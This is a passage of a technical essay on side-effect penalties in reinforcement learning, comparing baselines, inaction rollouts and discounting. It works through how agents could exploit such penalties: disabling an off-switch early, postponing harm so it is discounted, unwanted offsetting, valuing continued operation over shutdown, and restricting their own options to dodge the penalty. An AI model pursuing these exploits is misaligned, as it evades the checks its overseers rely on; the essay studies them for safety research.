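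At γ = 0.99, the permanent rescue then incurs a penalty of about 51λ instead of 1.5λ. In the table, rescuing a doomed vase also now incurs exactly the same penalty as breaking a safe one. Krakovna had objected to this symmetry in earlier impact penalties, which measured how far the actual world was from the default outcome but ignored the direction of the difference. She expected relative reachability to remove the incentive to offset. In the later experiments, only the version that omits both the discount and the gains removed it.

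The summary *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* describes the deviation measure as a filter on the properties of the baseline. The initial inaction baseline creates the incentive to offset, and the measure determines how much that incentive affects the agent. The summary treats the choice between losses and differences as a minor matter for offsetting, on the grounds that the stepwise inaction baseline is better anyway. But a designer who keeps the initial inaction baseline faces a conflict. AUP counts gains so that an agent has less reason to avoid shutdown, but counting gains also penalizes the agent for leaving a successful rescue in place.

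### When the comparison world drifts away

Under the initial inaction baseline, the actual world and the comparison world can also diverge for reasons that have little to do with the agent's task. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge for low-impact AI. Anything an AI does or fails to do changes the arrangement of particles, and these differences compound over time.

Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice instead of Bob. Alice wins by that vote. They argue that making the breakfast should still count as low-impact, because any number of small events could have swung such a close election. Naiff and Goel give an even more ordinary example. Lifting a finger can alter the weather, which can delay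 a conception by a few seconds, so that a different person is born and history changes.

Suppose that any action, however harmless, sets off a drift that adds 0.2 to the penalty at every step from the hundredth onwards. At γ = 0.99, the total discounted penalty from that drift is 0.37 × 20, or about 7.3. An agent will do nothing if its whole task is worth less than this. If the task is worth more, the agent will act, but the drift adds the same penalty whether it works carefully or carelessly, so this part of the penalty does nothing to prevent harm.

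Lindner and colleagues call the resulting pressure to stay idle an "inaction incentive". If λ is high, the agent does not act at all. If the designer lowers λ until the agent acts, the penalty may be too weak to prevent real side effects, because the measure doesn't distinguish them from chaotic changes. How much this matters depends on which actions set off the drift. An agent can do most jobs without firing a weapon but almost none without moving.

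The stepwise inaction baseline does not solve the problem, because the world after an action also diverges from the world after a no-op, and inaction rollouts extend the comparison to times when that divergence is large. The formula implies that the agent would then be penalized for drift each time it acts, whereas under the initial inaction baseline its first action already makes the two worlds diverge.

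Armstrong and Levinstein propose comparing predictions instead of single histories. They describe the world by very many broad variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if they match on all these variables. The penalty is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values. If nobody can foresee how breakfast will affect the vote, Alice's chance of winning is about the same with and without the AI, and the breakfast incurs almost no penalty.

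This solution depends on the AI being unable to predict some effects of its actions. An AI that could work out which breakfast would elect Alice would see a large difference between the two probabilities. Lindner and colleagues therefore expect the inaction incentive to grow as agents get better at predicting. They advise against limiting this ability, because an agent needs it to avoid side effects. They add that broad variables do not make the world less chaotic, since the weather is still visible in them, and that an advanced AI might replace the designer's variables with finer ones.

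Even perfectly predictable effects can outweigh the ones that matter. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. Lindner and colleagues similarly note that the weather changes an agent causes by moving around rarely matter, unless it causes a hurricane. To treat these cases differently, the deviation measure needs some information about what people value. Krakovna told AXRP that she doubts a useful impact measure can work without such information, and suggested that designers could supply it through how they represent states or weight different reachable options.

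## Delayed effects: how postponing harm makes it cheaper

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, an agent has no incentive to offset because it is penalized for each change only once, when it acts. The penalty therefore has to include consequences that have not happened yet. A comparison one step ahead can miss them. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, but in one version of it, a harm adds less to the penalty the later it begins.

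### Why a one-step comparison misses the falling vase

Suppose the deviation measure only counts broken vases. An agent that drops a vase from a tall building then receives no penalty, because the vase is still whole one step later, and after that its fall is part of the baseline.

Reachability and attainable utility can detect harm earlier than a count of broken vases, because they measure what the agent could still achieve from a given state. If the agent drops a vase that nobody can catch, an exact value function for a goal that requires the vase falls immediately, so even a one-step comparison detects the loss. The comparison still fails when the agent could intervene later. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) describe an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt, where it breaks two steps later. At first the agent can still retrieve the vase, so what it can achieve has hardly changed. Once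 the agent can no longer save the vase, the baseline includes the loss too.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* still uses the one-step comparison, computing its penalty from the difference in value between an action and a no-op in the same state.

### The off-switch: 1 instead of 250

In a numerical example from Turner and colleagues, the environment shuts an agent down unless the agent disables an off-switch within the first two time steps. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step in which the agent is running. With γ at its default of 0.996, an agent that runs forever receives a discounted total of 1 ÷ (1 − γ) = 250.

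If the agent disables the switch at the first step, Turner and colleagues put the value of that action for the auxiliary goal at 250. They put the value of doing nothing at γ ÷ (1 − γ) = 249, because an agent pursuing this goal could wait one step and disable the switch at the second. The penalty before scaling is the difference, which is 1. (By their own definitions, the agent would also seem to collect its reward while it waits, which would make the difference 0.)

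If the agent instead waits until the second step, another no-op would lead to shutdown, so disabling the switch then changes the attainable utility by about 250. The agent can avoid almost the whole penalty by disabling the switch one step earlier.

In Turner and colleagues' gridworld, the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The penalty for disabling the switch at the first step is less than 0.003, after dividing by the value of doing nothing (249) and multiplying by the default λ of 0.67.

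In the experiments, AUP with the one-step comparison disabled the switch unless λ was above 1, where the penalty for ending the episode at the goal exceeds the reward for getting there. AUP with simulated futures left the switch alone at the default λ. The two agents also differed in that the first learned by trial and error, while the second planned with a perfect model of the environment. Still, the calculation predicts the first agent's failure, and Turner and colleagues explain it in the same way. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), repeats the example and the remedy.

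### Two kinds of inaction rollout

Inaction rollouts close this gap by comparing what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing with what would happen if it did nothing from the start. In the off-switch example, the agent is still running at the end of the first rollout and shut down at the end of the second, so the penalty reflects the full difference.

Turner and colleagues compare the rollouts at a single future step. If xₙ and bₙ are the states after n idle steps in the actual and the baseline rollout, the penalty for goal i depends on

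|Vᵢ(bₙ) − Vᵢ(xₙ)|.

In their tests, the simulated agent took the action and then idled until time step 9, when the comparison took place. Episodes could last 20 steps, but a loss that began at step 10 would not have been counted. The results did not depend much on the length of the rollout if it was long enough to include the relevant events, as one would expect in small gridworlds where everything important happens within a few steps. In a larger environment, the designer would have to know in advance how long harm can take to appear. Naiff and Goel list this as one of the main problems with baselines that look ahead.

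The formula also implies that a single comparison can miss harm that ends before step n. If an action floods a room for six steps and the water then drains without damage, the two rollouts may be identical at step 9.

Krakovna and colleagues (2018) avoid a fixed horizon by summing over all future steps in the rollout value given earlier, where the state after n idle steps has a weight of (1 − γ)γⁿ. The penalty depends on how much the rollout values of the actual and baseline states differ. For the unreachability measure, they calculate how reachable each baseline state is from the actual state at the same step, average the results using the same weights, and subtract that average from 1.

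This sum includes every future step, but an early loss and a later gain can cancel out. Suppose an action lowers the value of a goal by 1 for fifty steps and raises it by 1 from then on. At γ = 0.99, the first fifty steps carry 39 per cent of the weight and all later steps carry 61 per cent, so the rollout value rises and a penalty that counts only losses is zero. The post *(In)action rollouts* describes a stricter measure that compares the two futures at each step before adding up the results. In this example, it would give a penalty of 0.39.

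Krakovna and colleagues did not test their discounted sum on the off-switch environment because their implementation required a deterministic environment, and this one was not. They refer to Turner and colleagues for results with a single future step. The experimental evidence that rollouts solve the off-switch problem therefore covers only the fixed-step version.

### How much a late loss counts

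Suppose that an action causes a permanent loss of size D in the value of some goal, and that the loss begins k steps later. Until then, the two rollouts have the same value at every step. From step k on, they differ by D. The difference between the rollout values is

(1 − γ) · D · (γᵏ + γᵏ⁺¹ + γᵏ⁺² + …) = γᵏD.

The table gives γᵏ, the share of the loss that enters the penalty.

| γ | Loss begins after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
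|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| 0.996 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

At γ = 0.99, the penalty for a permanent loss halves with every 69 steps of delay.

This derivation assumes that the value function does not reflect the loss before it happens. The assumption holds for a function that measures only present conditions, such as a count of broken vases. It also holds approximately for an exact value function if the agent could still prevent the loss until step k, because the value of each state is the value of the best course of action available from it.

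*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls a state irrecoverable if it is not yet harmful but leads to harm whatever the agent does. The paper's example is a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but can no longer stop in time. With an exact value function, k in the formula is roughly the number of steps until the simulated future reaches an irrecoverable state, which may happen well before the visible damage.

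If an action makes a loss unavoidable at once, the discount can matter less. Consider a vase that nobody can save and that will break in k steps. For a goal that requires bringing the vase to a place the agent can no longer reach in time, the value falls to zero immediately, and the whole loss counts. For a goal that pays 1 at every step while the vase is whole, the value falls at first by only γᵏ of the total, and by more as the breakage gets closer. If this goal uses the same γ, adding up the rollout gives a share of

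γᵏ · [1 + k(1 − γ)].

At γ = 0.99, this share is 0.73 for a delay of 100 steps and 0.04 for a delay of 500 steps. These shares are higher than 0.37 and 0.007, but long delays still greatly reduce the penalty for the harm.

Could a larger penalty weight make up for the delay? Thomas and colleagues answer a similar question for agents whose designers have listed the unsafe states. In their model, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and pays C at every step. They assume that an irrecoverable state leads to an unsafe one within H steps. An optimal agent then always prefers a safe action to an unsafe one if

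C > (r_max − r_min) ÷ γᴴ − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step. The first term grows with H because the agent can collect rewards until the harm occurs, and because the discount shrinks the penalties that follow. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.11 for H = 10, 1.7 for H = 100 and 151 for H = 500.

A side-effect penalty has no list of unsafe states, so the designer can't raise the penalty for distant harm alone. To give a loss 500 steps away its full weight at γ = 0.99, the designer would have to multiply the penalty coefficient λ by 152. The penalty for every immediate change, including harmless ones, would also be 152 times as large, and the agent would probably stop doing its task.

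### When an agent gains by postponing harm

A smaller penalty for later harm gives the agent a reason to postpone harm only if doing so does not also postpone the reward. For example, suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for emptying a container of chemicals. It can pour the chemicals into a drain, which pollutes the groundwater immediately. It can put them in a thin drum that will rust through after 500 steps and cause the same pollution. Someone could replace the drum before then, so the value functions barely drop until it leaks. The robot can also take the chemicals to a treatment plant, which does no harm but takes two steps longer.

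With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 2 for immediate pollution, the robot's options are worth:

| Option | Discounted reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | 1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| Thin drum | 1.00 | 0.013 | 0.987 |
| Treatment plant | 0.98 | 0 | 0.980 |

The penalty keeps the robot from using the drain, but the robot then chooses the drum, because the delayed pollution lowers its return less than a two-step detour would. A fixed-step comparison nine steps ahead would not penalize the drum's pollution.

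The initial inaction baseline also reduces the penalty for delayed harm, because the agent's return discounts later penalties. Under this baseline, the robot receives a penalty for the polluted water at each step after the leak. If the penalty is 0.2 per step, the discounted total is 20 for an immediate leak and 0.13 for a leak after 500 steps. However, the robot has a reason to replace the drum before it leaks, because doing so avoids these penalties. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot has already received the penalty by then, so replacing the drum would not avoid it. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) recommend the initial baseline because of this difference, which they illustrate with a door that an agent leaves open.

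The incentive disappears if the reward and the harm move together. Suppose that an action brings a reward r and a penalty P, and that the agent can take it now or m steps later. Waiting changes the value of the action from r − P to

γᵐ(r − P).

The agent does best to act now if r is larger than P and never to act if r is smaller, so in either case it gains nothing by scheduling the harm for later. But an agent that can't avoid a net loss gains by delaying that loss, because discounting shrinks it.

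Designers sometimes want an agent to postpone a bad outcome. *Reinforcement Learning*, the textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, uses the example of a machine that balances a pole. If the machine receives −1 when the pole falls and 0 otherwise, a fall after K steps gives a return of about −γᴷ⁻¹, so the machine tries to keep the pole upright for as long as possible. Postponing the fall is the task in this case, whereas in the drum example the same pollution happens later.

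If an agent is penalized only when a deviation occurs, it receives no penalty for harm that happens after the episode ends, such as the drum leaking one step later. Rollouts can prevent this because they penalize the agent when it acts, but only if the simulation continues past the end of the episode. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) reports a related problem in a training method that scales down the whole reward as the probability of termination rises, so the penalties vanish as termination becomes certain.

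The drum example and the conditions for postponement are derived from the formulas. None of the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues or Krakovna and colleagues let the agent choose between causing the same harm now and causing it later. The off-switch test shows only that agents exploit a penalty that misses a delayed effect. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) supports the basic premise for a different quantity, the agent's risk of entering an error state. It notes that discounting this risk gives more weight to errors in the near future.

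### Discounting harm more slowly

A designer could discount harm more slowly than reward. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* suggests keeping two estimates of the risk in each state, a discounted one for learning and an undiscounted one for checking whether the risk exceeds the permitted limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a more general approach, in which the agent maximises its task return while keeping the expected discounted number of steps in unsafe states below a threshold. This count has its own discount factor.

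Inaction rollouts could also have their own discount factor. If the agent discounted its rewards at 0.99 and its rollouts at 0.999, a permanent loss that begins after 500 steps would enter the penalty at 61 per cent of its full weight instead of 0.7 per cent. In the example above, the penalty for the drum would rise from 0.013 to 1.2, and the robot would go to the treatment plant.

However, raising γ would reduce the penalty for brief harm. The weights in the rollout add up to 1, so more weight on the distant future leaves less for the next few steps. A harm that begins at once and lasts ten steps has a weight of 1 − γ¹⁰, which is 0.096 at γ = 0.99 and 0.01 at γ = 0.999. The slower discount is a poor choice when brief harm can be serious, such as when a robot blocks a fire exit for ten one-minute steps.

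The simulations would also have to be longer. A rollout needs about 460 steps to cover 99 per cent of the weight at γ = 0.99, and about 4,600 at γ = 0.999. This only adds computing time if the model is perfect, but a learned model's errors accumulate because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. Thomas and colleagues give this as a reason to keep predictions short. In their experiments with simulated walking robots, they tried rollouts of five and ten steps and found that ten worked slightly better. They argue that such short predictions are often enough to avoid accidents like a collision or a fall, where little time passes between the mistake and the harm. The delay is much longer with a rusting drum, so predictions this short would miss the harm.

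### Which policy to simulate

Inaction rollouts also have a problem that no discount factor can solve. Lindner and colleagues object that the simulated agent takes one action and can then do nothing more. If a robot jumps, the rollout includes the jump but not the movements the robot would have used to land, so the penalty includes a crash that the robot did not plan to cause. The penalty can likewise overstate the impact of any action that is safe only as part of a sequence.

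Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating a different policy after the action, such as the agent's current policy, while keeping inaction for the baseline. The method of Thomas and colleagues already simulates the agent's own policy, but it uses the results to train the agent to avoid listed unsafe states rather than to compare two worlds. *(In)action rollouts* likewise notes that the simulated policy can be any fixed policy. For driving, Krakovna and colleagues (2018) mention following the road as a better default than the no-op, but add that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task.

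Simulating the agent's own policy can penalize the same harm repeatedly if the penalty applies at every step. Suppose that a robot's plan takes ten steps and the last one breaks a vase. At the first step, the simulated plan ends with a broken vase and the inaction baseline does not, so the robot is penalized. The comparison gives nearly the same result at each later step up to the tenth. The robot is therefore penalized about ten times for one vase, and a slower plan with the same outcome would receive a larger total penalty. This problem follows from combining the proposed rollout with a stepwise baseline; Lindner and colleagues do not discuss it.

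A single penalty at the start of the episode would avoid the repetition. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) proposes comparing one rollout of the agent's policy with one inaction rollout from the initial state. A commenter objected that the penalty would then depend on the agent's complete policy, which makes standard learning methods harder to apply. Krakovna replied that the agent could pick a random number N, simulate both policies for N steps and compare the resulting states. This requires a complete model of the environment, whereas an inaction rollout only requires a prediction of what happens when the agent does nothing.

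Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent chooses a policy for the next τ steps and compares the outcome with τ steps of inaction. Within that window, this works like the initial inaction baseline, so the agent can jump and land, or open a door and close it again, without being penalized for the intermediate state. The agent can also undo useful work within the window, and the penalty again misses harm that begins after step τ. They think this may be acceptable because they consider early offsetting less dangerous than late offsetting.

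Simulating the agent's own policy also assumes that the agent will be able to complete its plan. If a robot loses power in mid-jump, it crashes, as the inaction rollout predicts. A designer who expects to interrupt the agent may therefore want to calculate the penalty for a jump as if the robot will not control its landing, even though this makes some safe plans look dangerous.

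## Penalties charged once: early drastic action and no reason to undo it

Even with inaction rollouts, the stepwise inaction baseline penalizes an agent only once for each change, then treats the changed world as normal. This removes the incentive to offset, but it also lets a patient agent make a permanent change for a penalty that is small compared with its long-term reward, and gives the agent no reason to stop harm it has already set in motion.

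### One payment for a permanent change

Suppose that a robot delivers parcels in an office building and can break a hole through a wall. The hole shortens every later trip, which brings in an extra reward of b at each step from the next one on. The robot pays λd at the step when it breaks the wall and nothing afterwards, because one step later the baseline already contains the hole. Its discounted gain is

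γb + γ²b + γ³b + … − λd = bγ ÷ (1 − γ) − λd

so breaking the wall pays if bγ ÷ (1 − γ) is larger than λd. Under the initial inaction baseline, the wall stays intact in the comparison world. The robot would then pay λd at every step, or λd ÷ (1 − γ) in total. With λd = 5 and b = 0.1, the amounts are:

| γ | Benefit of the hole | Cost under the stepwise inaction baseline | Cost under the initial inaction baseline |
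|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 5 | 500 |
| 0.999 | 99.9 | 5 | 5,000 |

At γ = 0.9, the robot loses by breaking the wall under either baseline. Under the stepwise baseline, it breaks even at a γ of about 0.98 and gains 4.9 at γ = 0.99. Under the initial inaction baseline, raising γ doesn't make breaking the wall worthwhile, because the benefit and the penalty both recur. The robot would gain only if bγ were larger than λd, which is impossible with these numbers. These figures are calculated from the formulas for illustration, not measured in an experiment.

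The robot also has a reason to hurry. At γ = 0.99, waiting 100 steps shrinks the gain from 4.9 to 1.8. In an episode of fixed length, the robot has to break the wall while at least 70 steps remain for the benefit to outweigh the penalty. Short tests can therefore miss the incentive. Krakovna and colleagues' episodes with the vase on the belt lasted 20 steps, long enough for the hole to bring a benefit of less than 2 against a penalty of 5.

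A larger λ would protect the wall, but the required size depends on γ, since λd has to exceed 9.9 at γ = 0.99 and 99.9 at γ = 0.999. Dividing the penalty by 1 − γ would penalize a permanent change as much as the initial inaction baseline does, but it would penalize temporary changes just as much. In an inaction rollout, the simulated robot never puts back a chair it has pushed aside, so a robot that plans to return the chair after three steps would get the same penalty as one that moves it permanently.

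Relative reachability also can't exceed 1, so the penalty for a single change is at most λ, however drastic the change is. The penalty for further damage also shrinks. In a version of the earlier two-vase example with many vases, each further breakage removes half of the states that were still reachable, so the sixth vase accounts for only one sixty-fourth of the total. At λ = 1, the penalty for breaking the sixth vase is therefore about 0.016, slightly less than the loss of about 0.017 from the two-step detour in the example at the start. The agent would walk around the first five vases if they were all still whole, but if it had already broken five, it would break the sixth.

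The post *test cases for impact regularisation methods*, by Daniel Filan of AXRP, checks for this kind of recklessness by testing whether an agent that has knocked over one vase still walks around a second. Filan knew of no method that failed this test. By the calculation above, an agent can pass with two vases but fail with six. Under the initial inaction baseline, the same penalties would recur at every step, so breaking the sixth vase would add as much as 1.6 to the total penalty at γ = 0.99, and the agent would avoid it.

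### The open door and the red light

Krakovna, posting as Vika, described an agent that must open the front door of a house to go to a shop. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) turned this into a small decision problem. Wind blows in and knocks over a vase unless the agent closes the door once it is outside.

If an inaction rollout starts when the agent opens the door, it ends with a broken vase, because the simulated agent does nothing more. The agent therefore receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whatever it does next. From then on, a broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty.

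We can put numbers on this. Reaching the shop earns 1 and takes five more steps after the door is open, or six if the agent closes it. The loss of the vase costs 0.5 and nothing else adds to the penalty. With γ = 0.99, and ignoring the short delay before the wind arrives, the agent's totals are:

| Baseline and deviation measure | Leave the door open | Close the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, losses only | 0.45 | 0.44 |
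| Stepwise inaction, losses and gains | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Initial inaction, losses only | −1.48 | 0.94 |

In the first row, the agent receives the same penalty for the vase whether or not it closes the door, so closing the door only delays its reward. Discounting makes this delay slightly worse for the agent, which would otherwise be indifferent. In the second row, the agent is penalized again for closing the door, because an intact vase now departs from the default. Krakovna described this second penalty on AXRP. Under the initial inaction baseline, the agent would receive a penalty of 0.5 at each of the five steps on which the vase lay broken, so it closes the door.

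Under the stepwise baseline, no value of λ makes the agent both go out and close the door. If the charge for opening the door is higher than the value of reaching the shop, the agent stays at home. If the charge is lower, it goes out and leaves the door open.

In the other example from Vika's post, an agent drives along a straight road and earns a reward at the far end. Once it has accelerated, the car keeps its speed by default and will hit a pedestrian crossing at a red light ahead unless the agent brakes. The rollout predicts this collision, so the agent receives a penalty for the pedestrian's death when it accelerates. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent later stops at the light. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default, and the agent would probably receive a further penalty for braking.

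Stuart Armstrong commented under the post that the stepwise penalty is time-inconsistent, because the same death counts as a large impact before the agent accelerates and as no impact one step later. He also thought the example showed that the measure needs to take meaning into account, since killing a pedestrian is bad but startling a pigeon into flight is fine. Krakovna disagreed, arguing that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo either effect, and that the deviation measure should treat the pedestrian's death as the larger effect because it removes more options.

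No experiment has tested either example. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) tested their agents on sushi, vases, boxes and coins, but not on the door. The argument needs little testing, though, because it follows directly from the definition of the baseline.

### Harm that the agent discovers late

In both examples the agent is penalized once, but if it does not foresee the harm, it may never be penalized at all. Suppose it opens the door without knowing about the wind and learns of it only outside. The rollout at the door predicted an intact vase, so the agent received no penalty. By the time its prediction improves, the baseline already includes the broken vase.

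*Test cases for impact regularisation methods* makes this point with an example that Adam Gleave suggested. An agent has built most of a nuclear power plant, which will soon start running and emit dangerous radiation unless someone adds the safety features. Under a stepwise baseline, the agent has no reason to add them. Filan objects that the impact of a job then depends on the order of the work. An agent that installs the reactor before the shielding is penalised for a disaster it intends to prevent, while one that installs the shielding first never faces a rollout that ends in radiation.

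This dependence on order can be useful. If someone might switch the agent off halfway through, the shielding should come first. But many jobs don't allow a safe order. A person has to open a door before closing it behind them, and a car has to move before it can stop.

### When doing nothing means a crash

The stepwise baseline also fails when an agent must keep acting to prevent an accident. In the winding-road case from Krakovna and colleagues (2018), the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee because the no-op would crash the car.

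Rollouts barely improve this. If the simulated car leaves the road after three steps, the two futures differ only during those three steps, when the coffee is in the cup in one and on the seat in the other. At γ = 0.99, the discounted rollout sum gives those steps a combined weight of 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent. The same reduction applies to the penalty for any smaller damage that the crash would also cause.

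Lindner and colleagues consider the problem worse for the stepwise inaction baseline than for the initial inaction baseline, because the stepwise baseline assumes inaction that starts in the middle of the task. If the car was parked when the episode began, the initial inaction baseline compares the spill with a parked car and an upright cup, so the agent receives a penalty for the spill.

The natural remedy is a better default than the no-op. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could write a policy known to be safe, but they warn that this takes a lot of time and is not always feasible. They think researchers must solve this problem before anyone uses impact penalties for continuous control, such as driving. Turner, commenting on Vika's post, proposed training a "dumber" policy and using it as the default at each state. Such a policy would keep the car on the road, but the agent would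 not be penalized for damage that the policy would also have caused.

### Wanted and unwanted offsetting

An agent that closes the door is offsetting, just like one that puts a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Designers want the first behaviour and not the second. The baselines handle the two cases as follows:

| Baseline | Gives a reason to close the door | Gives a reason to put the vase back |
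|---|---|---|
| Starting-state | Yes | No |
| Initial inaction | Yes | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | No | No |

The starting-state baseline gives the right answers in both columns, but it rewards interference. The remaining choice is a trade-off, because a baseline that ignores the agent's past actions removes both the incentive to undo finished work and the incentive to stop delayed harm. When Krakovna and colleagues wrote their 2018 paper, Krakovna thought the stepwise baseline was clearly the better of the two. In 2021 she told AXRP that she no longer considered it a good idea.

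The two cases differ in the purpose of the task. The agent opens the door only to reach the shop, and nobody wants the draught or the burglars that may follow, but it takes the vase off the belt to keep the vase whole. Lindner and colleagues generalise this distinction, arguing that offsetting is desirable for states that are instrumental to the task and undesirable for consequences of completing it.

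Completing a task can have effects far beyond the result the designer had in mind. In another case from *test cases for impact regularisation methods*, an agent paints a car pink. The owner would normally notice and post about it online, changing the contents of many computers and minds. None of this would happen if the agent had stayed idle, so under the initial inaction baseline, the agent could reduce its penalty by tricking the owner into not noticing the new colour.

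### Rewarding the task for as long as it stays done

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) return to the initial inaction baseline and keep their reward for every step on which the vase is whole, so that the task reward prevents unwanted offsetting. They argue that it is reasonable to rely on the task reward for this. A designer can't list everything an agent should not do, but specifying what the agent should do includes specifying which effects belong to the task.

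With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.2 per step, keeping the vase whole is worth 0.8 ÷ (1 − γ), which is 80 at γ = 0.99. Breaking it after three steps is worth about 2.4. Since the reward and the penalty now recur together, keeping the vase whole is better at every discount factor, as long as each step's reward exceeds its penalty.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

- The states that follow completion can have side effects of their own, and a reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make the agent accept them. In the example, the designer needed a reward of just over 0.2 and chose 1. If the agent can't complete the task harmlessly, it will accept up to 0.8 per step in additional damage.
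- Many tasks have no state in which they are done. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and earns a reward in proportion to the production rate. It collects reward throughout the episode, and there is no finished state to reward.
- An agent that goes on earning after it has finished has a new reason to prevent its own shutdown. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 per step makes staying switched on worth 100.

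Krakovna acknowledged on AXRP that the proposal also means more work for whoever writes the reward, which side-effect penalties were supposed to reduce. A program can compute the stepwise baseline from the previous state alone, which suits standard learning algorithms, but the initial inaction baseline also requires the number of steps since the episode began. Krakovna's post suggests avoiding this by drawing one state at random from the initial inaction rollout and comparing the actual world with that.

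### Restarting the baseline at each reward

If the designer can't write such a reward, the same post suggests keeping the initial inaction baseline but restarting it whenever the agent earns a task reward. The penalty then compares the actual world with one in which the agent did nothing after its most recent reward.

This gives the right result in both examples. Taking the vase off the belt earns a reward, so the baseline restarts with the vase safe and the agent gains nothing by putting it back. Opening the door earns no reward, so the door is still closed in the baseline and the agent has a reason to close the real one. The method also needs inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode. Otherwise the agent could leave the door open and collect its reward before the wind arrives, and the baseline would restart with the coming damage already included.

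The proposal assumes that rewards are rare and come only for real achievements, but many designers add small rewards along the way to help an agent learn. If the driving agent earned a reward for every metre, the baseline would restart at every step and become the stepwise inaction baseline, with all of its faults. Even with rare rewards, the agent is penalized only once for harm that is still on its way when the baseline restarts. If the power-plant agent earns its reward when the reactor starts, it is penalized once for the predicted radiation and then has no reason to add the shielding.

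Krakovna told AXRP that restarting the baseline "feels a bit hacky". She knew what a good baseline should achieve but not which baseline would achieve it, and she called this a problem for future work.

### Tracing what the task causes

Lindner and colleagues propose separating the two kinds of effect with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The designer marks the state that completes the task. Whatever follows from that state in the graph is a consequence of the task, and the baseline should stop the agent from undoing it. The agent may offset everything else. "Vase off the belt" leads to "vase whole", so the agent must leave the vase alone. The open door does not follow from the agent's arrival at the shop, so the agent may close it.

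Someone has to supply the graph, and the method works only for tasks with a goal state. Lindner and colleagues leave other tasks as an open issue. They think causal influence diagrams, which are graphs that also represent an agent's decisions and rewards, could provide the mathematics for those tasks.

The power plant raises a further difficulty, which Lindner and colleagues do not discuss in connection with the graph. The running plant produces both electricity and radiation, so a rule that protects every consequence of the completed task would also protect the radiation. Telling them apart would require labelling the consequences people want in the graph, which is much the same work as writing the more detailed task reward.

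### Charging for the final state

Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All’s Well That Ends Well*, take a different approach, with a penalty whose total depends only on the agent's final impact on the environment. As Naiff and Goel present it, the penalty at each step is

γ · d(after the action) − d(before the action)

where d is the distance between the actual world and the baseline. The agent pays when it moves the world away from the baseline and gets a refund when it moves the world back. Over an episode of T steps that begins at the baseline, the discounted penalties add up to γᵀ times the final distance, because all the intermediate terms cancel.

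An agent that opens a door and closes it again therefore incurs no net penalty, whereas the stepwise baseline would penalize it for opening the door and perhaps for closing it. Griffin and colleagues report that such penalties prevented side effects in a range of gridworlds while letting agents complete their tasks. However, the agent gets a refund for undoing the goal of its task as well as the steps it took to get there. If the comparison world is one in which the agent never acted, it earns a refund for putting the rescued vase back on the belt.

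The factor γᵀ also reduces the total penalty for lasting damage in longer episodes. While the world stays at a fixed distance d from the baseline, the formula gives (1 − γ)d back to the agent at every step. For the robot that breaks through the wall, with λd = 5 and γ = 0.99, the total penalty is 4.1 in an episode of 20 steps and 0.03 in one of 500. In an endless episode, the robot would eventually get the whole penalty back.

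## Self-restriction and subagents: changing what the penalty measures

The incentives described so far come from an agent's effects on the world around it. But relative reachability and AUP measure a state by what the agent could still achieve from it, so an agent can also lower its penalty by changing its own abilities. It can give up some of its options or build a second agent whose abilities the penalty doesn't include.

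### The two-button grid

In *Subagents and impact measures*, a 2020 sequence of posts, Armstrong calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up reward now to limit its later choices. He considers this a fault because such an agent can be exploited, losing reward to its environment and getting nothing useful in return.

In his example, a robot on a grid can move in four directions or take the no-op. It earns a reward the first time it stands on a blue button. The AUP penalty uses a single auxiliary goal, standing on a red button. From n steps away, the robot could obtain γⁿ for this goal. A step towards the red button therefore changes its attainable utility by γⁿ⁻¹ − γⁿ compared with standing still, and a step away changes it by a similar amount.

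The short route to the blue button takes 8 steps. It starts 7 squares from the red button, passes within 3 squares of it and ends 7 squares away. Its penalties add up to 2(γ³ − γ⁷) because the intermediate terms cancel. The long route takes 46 steps and goes from 7 squares away to 30 and back to 7, for a total of 2(γ⁷ − γ³⁰).

Armstrong then gives the robot a third option, which is to block its own downward move for a long time without using up a turn. The robot needs that move to reach the red button, so blocking it reduces the robot's attainable utility from γ⁷ to almost nothing and incurs a single penalty of at most γ⁷. After that, the short route incurs no penalty, because no step along it changes how soon the robot could reach the red button.

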